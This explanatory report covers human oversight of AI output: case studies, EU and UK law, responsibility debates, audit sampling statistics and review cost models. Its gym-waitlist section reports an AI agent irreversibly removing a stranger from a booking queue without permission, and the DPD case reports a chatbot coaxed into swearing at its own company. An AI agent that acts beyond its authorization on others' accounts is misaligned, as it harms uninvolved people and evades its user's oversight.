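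Some replies embarrass a company without directly costing anyone money. In January 2024, a customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel got the chatbot of DPD, a British delivery firm, to swear and to write a poem criticizing the company. The exchange spread on social media and DPD disabled the chatbot, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026). Almost any employee would have stopped that reply without looking anything up.

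### A summer reading list

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a supplement called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books for the summer, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited real novelists with invented titles, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende, according to CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who produced the list, had used AI for research and not checked the results.

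At least three organizations could have checked the AI-generated reading list. Buscaglia was working for King Features, which supplies comics and columns to newspapers. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who there was responsible for editing his material. The Inquirer's newsroom played no part in the supplement, and nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, reviewed it. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman said the company had wrongly assumed that an editor had already reviewed the supplement because it came from a newspaper publisher.

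Readers lost little more than the time some spent looking for novels that did not exist, but the people who produced and published the list lost more. King Features fired Buscaglia, who said the mistake was "on me 100 percent", as quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The Sun-Times decided not to charge subscribers for the edition. Its paid Sunday circulation was 51,000, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, so each dollar waived per subscriber could have cost it up to $51,000. The paper's credibility also suffered, although its own reporters had written none of the supplement.

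A reviewer who looked up the titles would almost certainly have caught this error. Checking all 15 in a library catalog would have taken perhaps a quarter of an hour. Just reading the list might not have been enough, because the invented books sounded like ones their supposed authors would write. A book blogger recognized the fakes the day after the Sun-Times printed them.

A full newsroom would probably have missed the problem too, because the circulation department had bought the supplement and the company had never made a habit of reviewing material from King Features. WBHM notes that a fifth of the Sun-Times's employees had accepted buyouts two months earlier. Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, blamed people's decisions, including her own quick approval of the deal. "AI didn't submit the stories, or send them out to partners", she wrote in an apology that Belshaw quotes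 at length in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. The company has since put its standards team and newsroom editors in charge of reviewing all licensed material.

### A place on a gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, a free program for AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes what followed. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the person in first place while testing the booking system, so Andrew was now third.

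Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the gym's software checked whether a user had the right to add someone to a list but not whether they had the right to remove someone. The stranger lost their place in the queue and could only rejoin at the back. They had no connection with the agent, and nobody appears to have told them what happened.

Most of the story comes from Andrew's own account and the messages he shared. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. People who accept the account still disagree about whose fault it was. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the result by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. But The Next Web points out that in the ABC's version, the agent removed the stranger before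 Andrew asked for anything.

Legal responsibility is just as uncertain. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom the ABC consulted, said that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. That leaves the user, the designer of the agent program, the developer of the model and the operator of the faulty booking system. Delaney thought liability would depend on what the user had authorized and which risks anyone could reasonably have foreseen. The stranger at the gym has no obvious company to claim against, as Air Canada's customers did.

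A permission prompt before the cancellation would probably have prevented it, if the prompt had made clear that the place belonged to somebody else. Andrew might have quickly approved a request that identified the reservation only by a long string of letters and numbers. He found the error when he promptly read the record afterwards, but by then nobody could reverse it. He later had the agent write an email telling the software company about the flaw. The agent waited for his approval before sending this harmless email, though it had not done so before cancelling a stranger's place.

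The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, responded with advice the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) told individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and keep a human in the loop, particularly where other people's services or accounts are involved. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so limiting the agent to such tasks would not have helped Andrew. The agent's access raised the stakes, because it could send any command that the booking system would accept. The refund shop should likewise judge its assistant by what it could do to an order or a customer's account, as well as by its intended job.

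### When the law settles the question

For some uses, the law requires human oversight whether or not its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

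Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so a person on the loop may be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

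These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they now start on August 2, 2028.

Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use and has little to do with how capable the model is. The Act's high-risk list doesn't cover refund assistants, but it does cover hiring, so a shop that used the same model to rank job applicants could be running a high-risk system. Even in a listed field, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting documents by type, unless they build profiles of individuals.

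Article 50(4) of the Act gives publishers a reason to review AI-generated text but doesn't require it. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Digital Omnibus did not delay this provision, which has applied since August 2, 2026.

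A list of beach novels probably does not inform the public on a matter of public interest. If it did, and a European newspaper printed a supplement like "Heat Index" today, the exemption would not cover it. The Act requires both editorial responsibility and human review. The newspaper might well hold editorial responsibility, but no one had reviewed the text of "Heat Index". The Sun-Times took a similar view of its own duty. In a statement reproduced in Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025), the paper called it unacceptable that readers had not been told the section came from outside the newsroom.

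Refund replies go to individual customers, so Article 50(4) doesn't cover them. Another paragraph of the same article requires suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. This requirement might apply to an assistant that sends its own replies, but it doesn't require anyone to check what the assistant writes.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is older and depends less on the type of technology. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then,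 the person can usually demand that a human look at the case, and can contest the result.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by adding an employee who approves everything. European regulators' guidance rules this out by requiring that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan, so Article 22 can still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision.

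The United Kingdom has now put a similar idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers may specify cases that do or do not qualify. The Act also loosened the rules from February 2026, so companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

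Refusing to refund a $20 kettle will rarely be significant enough to fall under either the European or the British rule, although neither sets a minimum sum and a refusal does involve a customer's rights under a contract. Closing a customer's account because the assistant suspects fraud would be more likely to qualify. The shop could have a person make that decision with little extra work, since it should come up rarely.

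Very little of this law applies to low-stakes uses, and none of it requires anyone to read an ordinary refund reply, meeting summary or draft sales email before it goes out. The law that does apply to them is older and takes effect after something has gone wrong. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal used the ordinary test for a careless false statement rather than any AI law: the company owed the customer a duty of care and made a misleading statement without taking reasonable care, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A company can choose any method of keeping its answers accurate, and human review is one way to show that it took care.

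### Whether a named reviewer is accountable

A company that has a reviewer can usually say who approved a bad output. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can make matters worse, because the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators, even though a control room light had led them to believe that an open valve was shut.

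The idea fits routine office work well. If a customer complains about a reply that an employee had eight seconds to approve, the employer can discipline the employee without changing the AI assistant, the staffing or the speed target.

Buscaglia's case shows that when one person accepts the blame, attention can shift away from the organizations that published the work without reading it. Bell resisted this by setting out the company's mistakes alongside Buscaglia's. Although Buscaglia took all the blame and lost his job, he is not a good example of a crumple zone, because he chose to use AI, did not disclose it (according to King Features), and had every opportunity to look up 15 titles.

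In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Research shows that they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. As a result, the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look safe. Agencies then adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to justify, and the people who chose those systems escape responsibility for them.

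Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before using it, the agency should have to show that doing so is appropriate and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works. The public, or its representatives, should then be able to review and reject that case. Green was writing about government decisions, such as who goes to jail before trial. A shop doesn't need public hearings about its replies to postage questions, but a manager who says the assistant is safe because an employee reads every reply should still be able to produce evidence that the employee finds mistakes.

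Defenders of human review can accept most of this and still want a named person, because removing the reviewer doesn't move responsibility to someone better placed to bear it. At the gym, no one had the job of approving the agent's actions, which left four possible defendants and a stranger who is still out of the queue. Neither newspaper assigned anyone to check the supplement, so everyone could assume someone else had. A person who knows a task is theirs has a reason to do it and can explain afterwards what they saw, and an unhappy customer can appeal to them. Such a person needs power, information, judgment and time, which are Crootof and colleagues' conditions for fair responsibility.

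These arguments rest on a few cases and don't establish how much difference a named person makes, but they do narrow the disagreement. Elish objects to blaming people for what they can't control, and Green objects to oversight without evidence that it works. Both objections apply to an employee hired mainly so that the shop can say a human was involved, but neither applies to a reviewer who can refuse a draft without penalty, has time to check it, and demonstrably catches errors.

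It helps to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. An employee can fairly answer for a reply that contradicts the order record on the screen. The manager who set the pace should answer for errors that nobody could have caught at that speed, and whoever gave the assistant access to customers' accounts should answer for what it does there. In the free postage case, an employee may have checked every draft against the refund rules and correctly approved them all, but the rules were out of date. The person whose job was to update them should answer for the $50,000.

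## Measuring how often the model is wrong

By the end of its first month with the assistant, the shop knows how many drafts its employees rewrote. The error rate is the share of the assistant's original drafts that the person responsible for refunds would send back. The number of rewrites doesn't measure this, because employees rewrite some acceptable drafts when they dislike the tone and approve some wrong ones when they miss the mistake. To find the error rate, the shop needs an audit, a careful check of a sample of drafts.

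### Running an audit

An audit starts with a written definition of an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, defines a defect as "whatever the task's owner would send back", such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. The shop's refund manager might count a draft as wrong if it breaks the refund rules, misstates a fact about the order or discloses another customer's details, but not if it is merely clumsy.

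The definition of an error can change the measured error rate severalfold. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found some issue in 81 percent of the answers, at least one significant issue in 45 percent, and a significant accuracy issue in 20 percent. A manager who defines an error after reading the drafts can end up choosing the error rate, even unintentionally.

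The shop then draws a random sample from the whole month, so that each of the 10,000 drafts has the same chance of selection. Taking the first 200 drafts on a Monday would include too many weekend orders, and taking only drafts that led to complaints would miss customers who received too much money and didn't report it. The software must save each draft before an employee edits it, so that the sample shows what the assistant originally wrote.

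The auditor who checks the sample should have no time limit. An employee at the inbox has about a minute per email, while an auditor might spend five, opening the order record and looking up the rule. Lijo recommends a blind audit, in which the auditor doesn't know how the work was done. At the shop, this means hiding whether an employee approved the draft, because an auditor who sees an approval is more likely to agree with it.

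Having a second language model check the drafts would cost less, but AI judges miss some kinds of error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested several on summaries of conversations and found that all of them struggled to spot changes in meaning. Even a fairly good judge can greatly overstate a low error rate. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that its AI judges of news answers agreed with experts 86 percent of the time. Suppose a judge of refund drafts was likewise wrong 14 percent of the time, on good and bad drafts alike. If 3 percent of the drafts were wrong, the judge would flag about 16 percent, and roughly five in six of the flagged drafts would be fine.

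Suppose a human auditor checks 200 drafts and finds 6 errors. The best single estimate of the error rate is 3 percent, or 300 wrong replies a month, but another random 200 drafts might easily have contained three errors or ten. The shop should therefore report an interval. The usual exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, finds the two error rates at which the result would start to look surprising:

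- At a true rate of 6.4 percent, a sample of 200 would contain 6 or fewer errors only 2.5 percent of the time.
- At a true rate of 1.1 percent, it would contain 6 or more errors only 2.5 percent of the time.

The 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 6.4 percent, or from 110 to 640 wrong replies a month. If the shop repeated the procedure many times, at least 95 percent of its intervals would contain the true rate. A common shortcut based on the bell curve gives 0.6 to 5.4 percent, which is too low. The shortcut fails completely when an auditor finds no errors, because the interval then runs from zero to zero.

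### When an audit finds no errors

A clean sample doesn't prove that the assistant makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that any one draft is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n drafts in a random sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

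p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor finds no errors in n drafts, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". The rule puts the whole 5 percent risk of being wrong on the upper limit, whereas the interval for 6 errors in 200 splits that risk between an upper and a lower limit.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no invented or distorted claims in 75 answers about cancer research papers. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 4 percent, or higher if errors tended to cluster in answers about the same paper.

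Suppose the shop wants to show that its assistant's error rate is below 2.5 percent, perhaps because review would cost more than it saves below that rate. It would need to audit about 120 drafts and find no errors, since 3/120 is 2.5 percent (the exact formula gives 119). If it found one error, it would need to audit about 190 drafts in total and find no others.

Even a good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 percent, well under the limit, it has only about a 30 percent chance of producing 120 clean drafts in a row. The shop should fix the sample size in advance and count every error. If it started again after each error until it got a clean run, a bad assistant would also pass with enough attempts.

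The work grows quickly as the limit falls:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean drafts needed | Hours of checking at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |

A shop that handles 10,000 emails a month can reasonably spend ten hours measuring the error rate, but probably not 250. Lijo works through a case in which checking drafts isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below about 0.85 percent, and finds that it takes 352 drafts without an error to show the rate is that low.

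*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that as errors become rarer, the number of checks needed rises even faster for a related measurement, the calibration of confidence scores. Some systems give each answer such a score, and a shop might hope to send employees only the drafts with low scores. To predict how many errors this would let through, it would want the scores to be well calibrated, so that drafts scored at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. The number of checked outputs needed for a useful measurement of calibration rises with the square of the improvement in the error rate, so a model with a tenth as many errors needs about a hundred times as many checks. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to sample needs only about ten times as many.

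Wang also finds a threshold where the sample size multiplied by the error rate is about 1. Below it, no method can detect a calibration problem as large as the error rate itself. Even at the threshold, a sample of 100 drafts from an assistant with a 1 percent error rate has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors.

The shop can't avoid this work by having the model grade its own outputs. Wang proves that without known right answers, an estimate of calibration may be badly wrong however many outputs it covers, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical outputs and scores. This is the worst case, and a model grading with access to the order record and refund rules could work out many of the right answers. But people would still need to check a sample of its grades to find out how reliable they were.

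### Hard cases and new versions

An average error rate can hide a group of emails that the assistant handles badly. Suppose questions about gift vouchers make up 5 percent of the shop's mail, and the assistant gets 40 percent of them wrong but only about 1 percent of everything else. The overall error rate is still 3 percent, but each month 200 of the 300 wrong replies go to the 500 customers who asked about vouchers.

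A random sample of 200 drafts would contain only about ten on vouchers, perhaps four of them wrong. An auditor who records the topic of each error might notice the pattern, but ten drafts are too few to measure it. The shop would have to audit about 4,000 drafts from the whole inbox to get 200 on vouchers, so drawing a separate random sample of voucher emails is much less work.

Published studies have found that how often a model goes wrong can vary with the question and its language. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9 percent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48 percent for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that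 day's news. The chatbots answered 79 percent correctly in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in each of the other five languages. The researchers traced most of the gap to searches that found English-language sources with different details.

The same team slipped small false assumptions into some questions. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on these. Customers often make similar mistakes. One might write that the shop's "60-day return window" is still open when the window is 30 days, and an assistant that accepts this will promise a refund the rules don't allow. An auditor could check for this by measuring the error rate separately for emails in which the customer misstates a rule.

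An audit also describes only the period it sampled. If the supplier replaces the model, the new version may fix old errors and introduce others, so the shop has to restart its count rather than add 30 clean drafts from the new version to 90 from the old one. This matters most to a shop that has used an audit to justify reducing its review. The shop can keep its definition of an error and run the saved emails through the new version, but someone still has to check the new drafts.

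New versions of a model are often better. Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent. But answers can also change between announced updates. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In a handful of cases they found clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

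An audit can also go out of date when something changes at the shop, such as a new refund rule, rewritten instructions for the assistant or a rush of returns after Christmas. Wang suggests estimating how long a calibration check lasts by dividing the tolerable change by the speed of drift, and the same calculation works for an error rate. If the shop can tolerate a rise of one percentage point and the error rate rises by a quarter of a point each month, it should repeat the audit after four months.

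### Errors in a chain of steps

So far the assistant has only drafted replies. An agent that handled a refund from start to finish might identify the customer, find the order, read the delivery date, look up the rule, examine a photo of the damage, decide, calculate the sum, pay it, update the stock record and write the reply. If each of these ten steps goes right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so nearly one refund in five would contain a mistake. To keep the error rate for the whole refund at 3 percent, each step would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time.

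How often the whole chain succeeds depends on how the errors are spread across emails. If the same few confusing emails fail at every step and the rest never fail, the chain could succeed 98 percent of the time. If no two failures fall on the same email, it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The usual calculation, which assumes that errors are independent, is therefore close to the worst case. An agent may also recover from an error, for example by detecting that the order it found belongs to someone else and searching again.

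Recording where each error began helps the shop decide what to fix. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and found that in 71.5 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find the right source. Chatbots that found the right source usually gave the right answer. If a refund agent has the same weakness, improving its search of the order records might help much more than using a more eloquent model.

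Long chains also make calibration harder to check. In Wang's model, the number of checked outputs needed can double with every step, so a ten-step chain can take 1,024 times as many as a single step. That result doesn't apply to a simple error rate. An auditor who compares finished refunds with the rules needs to find about 120 without an error to rule out an error rate of 2.5 percent, whether the agent took one step or ten.

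### Published error rates

A shop that doesn't want to audit its own drafts might look for a published figure. Many of these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and depend heavily on the tasks and scoring used. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 86.9 percent of one day's questions correctly when choosing from five options, but only about 70 to 71 percent when writing the answers themselves. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and found that they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. That rate is useful for judging resistance to misinformation, but a shop's customers rarely ask about such claims.

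Even the ranking of models can change from one study to another. In February 2026, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4 percent of Suzgun and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5. In Forum AI's results, released in May, ChatGPT made factual errors in about 9 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for Claude. The two studies probably tested different versions of the models and certainly asked different questions. A shop that used either study to choose a supplier could have made the wrong choice for refund emails.

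**News answers.** The EBU and BBC figures are now out of date, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using 30 core questions in 14 languages. Sourcing problems, such as links that did not support a claim, made up the largest part of the 45 percent and were significant in 31 percent of answers.

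Two large studies from 2026 measured how often chatbots are wrong. Suzgun and colleagues put 2,100 questions to each of six chatbots over two weeks in February, and 11.9 percent of the multiple-choice answers were wrong. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the answers. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar failure rate for written answers, but the match may be a coincidence because they graded a single fact per question, while Forum AI's judges looked for any mistake in the whole response.

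Vectara, an AI software company, ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarizing a document. In a May 2026 snapshot reprinted in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), the rate was 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), an automated detector scores the summaries, so the detector's mistakes affect these rates. Vectara has also replaced its original documents with a larger and deliberately harder set, so the rates aren't comparable with its older ones and shouldn't be expected for a one-page memo.

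Human readers have found similar weaknesses, though these studies don't give an overall error rate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people compared summaries by five recent models with human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They rated the human summaries as more faithful to the source and more informative, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored 51 summaries of clinical trials, and unsupported claims were the most serious problem. Both results suggest that an auditor should compare a summary with the original document, because reading the summary alone mostly tests its style.

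Companies rarely publish audits of customer-service replies written by language models, and there seems to be no public study of them as large as the studies of news answers. The closest recent evidence concerns questions about voting, which also depend on rules and deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the consultancy Dewey Square Group. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with about one in ten of ChatGPT's.

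In tests using questions about British public services, the Open Data Institute found that every model was highly variable, with a "long tail" of poor answers. Full Fact also tested such questions and found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A refund assistant could make the same kind of mistake by applying a shop's standard rules to a sale item or an overseas order when different rules apply.

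These chatbots had to find the rules themselves, mostly by searching the web, and Suzgun and colleagues found that most failures happened at that step. The shop can avoid much of that step by giving its assistant the order record and a current copy of the refund rules. The 3 percent in the refund example is therefore plausible, but no published figure confirms it.

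## Working out the error rate at which review pays

The shop's audit put the assistant's error rate at about 3 percent, or 300 wrong replies a month. Whether that justifies paying someone to read all 10,000 drafts depends on what a check costs, what a wrong reply costs, and how many wrong replies the reader would catch. Factories had long faced the same question about inspecting parts.

### Deming's inspection rule

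The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for when to inspect manufactured parts in *Out of the Crisis*. A company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective one through. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, and none if the share is lower.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of the book's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would pay only if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015 percent. Each television contained 60 circuits, and the company tested them all, losing nearly $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking everything would pay if more than one transaction in 2,000 was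 wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so checking everything would pay.

Suppose the refund shop pays its employees $30 an hour, so a one-minute check costs $0.50. Suppose also that a wrong reply costs $20 on average, counting customers' losses as well as the shop's own. Deming's rule gives a break-even error rate of 0.50/20, or 2.5 percent. If 3 percent of drafts are wrong, the shop should review every draft.

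Under this rule, it pays to review either every output or none, because each check costs the same and, on average, prevents the same loss.

SPC for Excel lists four assumptions behind that reasoning: the company is dealing with one kind of part, it tests the finished product before shipping it, a bad part always makes the product fail that test while a good part never does, and replacements are available. The inspector must also recognize every bad part. The supplier's process must be stable too, so a company that stops inspecting every part still has to check enough of them to know that the process hasn't changed.

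Some of these assumptions don't hold for a refund inbox. Nobody checks a reply again after it is sent, and some customers never report a mistake, so the $20 has to be an average across reported and unreported errors. The assumption about the inspector is a bigger problem, because employees miss errors.

Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, an inspection specialist, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of those cases, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

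### Reviewers who miss errors

Five quantities are enough to add an imperfect reviewer:

- p is the error rate.
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- L is the cost of an escaped error.
- R is the cost of repairing a wrong draft before it goes out.
- c is the cost of one check.

Without review, the average draft costs the shop p × L in errors. With review, the shop pays c for every draft, R for each wrong draft the reviewer fixes, and L for each one the reviewer misses. Subtracting one total from the other gives:

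Net gain per draft = p × d × (L − R) − c

Review breaks even when the gain is zero, which happens at an error rate of:

p = c / (d × (L − R))

If a repair takes two minutes, R is $1. An employee who catches 60 percent of wrong drafts then makes review worthwhile at error rates above 0.50/(0.6 × 19), or 4.4 percent. For an employee who catches only 20 percent, the figure is 13 percent. The table shows what reviewing 10,000 drafts a month would gain or lose:

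| Catch rate | Break-even error rate | Monthly result at 3% errors | Monthly result at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% | +$700 | +$4,500 |
| 60% | 4.4% | −$1,580 | +$700 |
| 30% | 8.8% | −$3,290 | −$2,150 |
| 20% | 13% | −$3,860 | −$3,100 |

The top row nearly matches Deming's rule. It gives 2.6 percent instead of 2.5 because the shop has to write a correct reply eventually, so catching an error saves $19 rather than the full $20.

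At the measured error rate of 3 percent, reviewers would have to catch about 88 percent of wrong drafts for review to pay for itself. The shop can only find out whether they do by testing them. Whether review pays also depends on the true error rate, which could be anywhere in the audit's range of 1.1 to 6.4 percent. If reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong drafts, the shop would lose about $3,750 a month at the low end of that range and gain about $2,300 a month at the high end.

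Reviewers also spoil some drafts that were right. An employee who misremembers the return window may "correct" a good reply into a wrong one. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, warned that unreliable inspection could demoralize workers by "classifying good product as defective, and the converse". If f is the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil, and each costs as much as any other wrong reply, the formula becomes:

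Net gain per draft = p × d × (L − R) − (1 − p) × f × L − c

With a 5 percent error rate, 9,500 drafts a month are correct. If reviewers spoil 1 percent of them, the 95 extra wrong replies cost $1,900, which turns the $700 gain into a $1,200 loss. The break-even error rate rises from 4.4 to 6.0 percent. Spoiling one correct draft in 270 would be enough to cancel the gain. Rewriting a good draft in a different tone does much less harm, since it wastes only a minute or two.

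### Compared with staff who write their own replies

The formula compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, but the shop could also go back to having employees write every reply. Suppose they take four minutes per email, which costs $2, and get 2 percent of replies wrong, which adds an average of $0.40 per email, for a total of $2.40.

At a 5 percent error rate, unreviewed drafts cost $1.00 each in errors. Drafts reviewed at a 60 percent catch rate cost $0.93 each, including the employee's time. After review, 2 percent of replies are still wrong, the same rate as when employees wrote them on their own. That comes to 200 wrong replies a month, as many as the shop sent before it bought the assistant, so the number alone doesn't show that review is failing.

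Review also stops paying when the error rate is high enough, because checking and repairing drafts then costs more than having employees write the replies themselves. For reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors, this happens at an error rate of about 22 percent. The shop should send the drafts unread if the error rate is below 4.4 percent, review them if it is between 4.4 and 22 percent, and have employees write the replies if it is above 22 percent.

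Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, finds the same pattern in a model of how scholars read papers. Readers trust authors with a strong reputation, ignore those with a weak one, and check only those in between. As checking takes more effort, this middle range shrinks from both ends and eventually disappears.

A poor catch rate can also leave no error rate at which review pays. If reviewers catch 20 percent of wrong drafts, review is cheaper than sending drafts unread only when the error rate is above 13 percent, but by 12 percent it is already cheaper for employees to write the replies themselves.

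Unaided people can have a high error rate on harder work. Lijo re-analyzed an experiment with management consultants in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one task because GPT-4 handled it badly. On that task, consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 15.5 percent got the answer wrong. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but 40 percent got it wrong. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. Lijo calls this figure the "break-even defect cost" and doubts that many clients would accept it.

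### How long to check

The calculations so far assume that each check takes exactly a minute. In practice, employees choose how long to look, and they catch more errors when they look longer. Lijo modeled that choice in October 2026, using mathematics that B.O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to describe searching.

The model measures all costs in minutes of work. If κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, an employee who checks for V minutes has a catch rate of:

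d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

The first moments of checking are the most productive. As the employee goes on without finding anything, the draft becomes more likely to be right, and each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. A sensible employee stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. That point arrives when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to:

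κ / (L − R)

If the error rate p is already below this threshold, the employee shouldn't check at all. If it is above, the right amount of checking is κ ln(p / threshold).

The threshold of remaining risk at which an employee stops checking doesn't depend on the error rate p. An employee with a bad assistant checks for longer than one with a good assistant, but the work they accept has the same share of errors. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that employees don't check at all.

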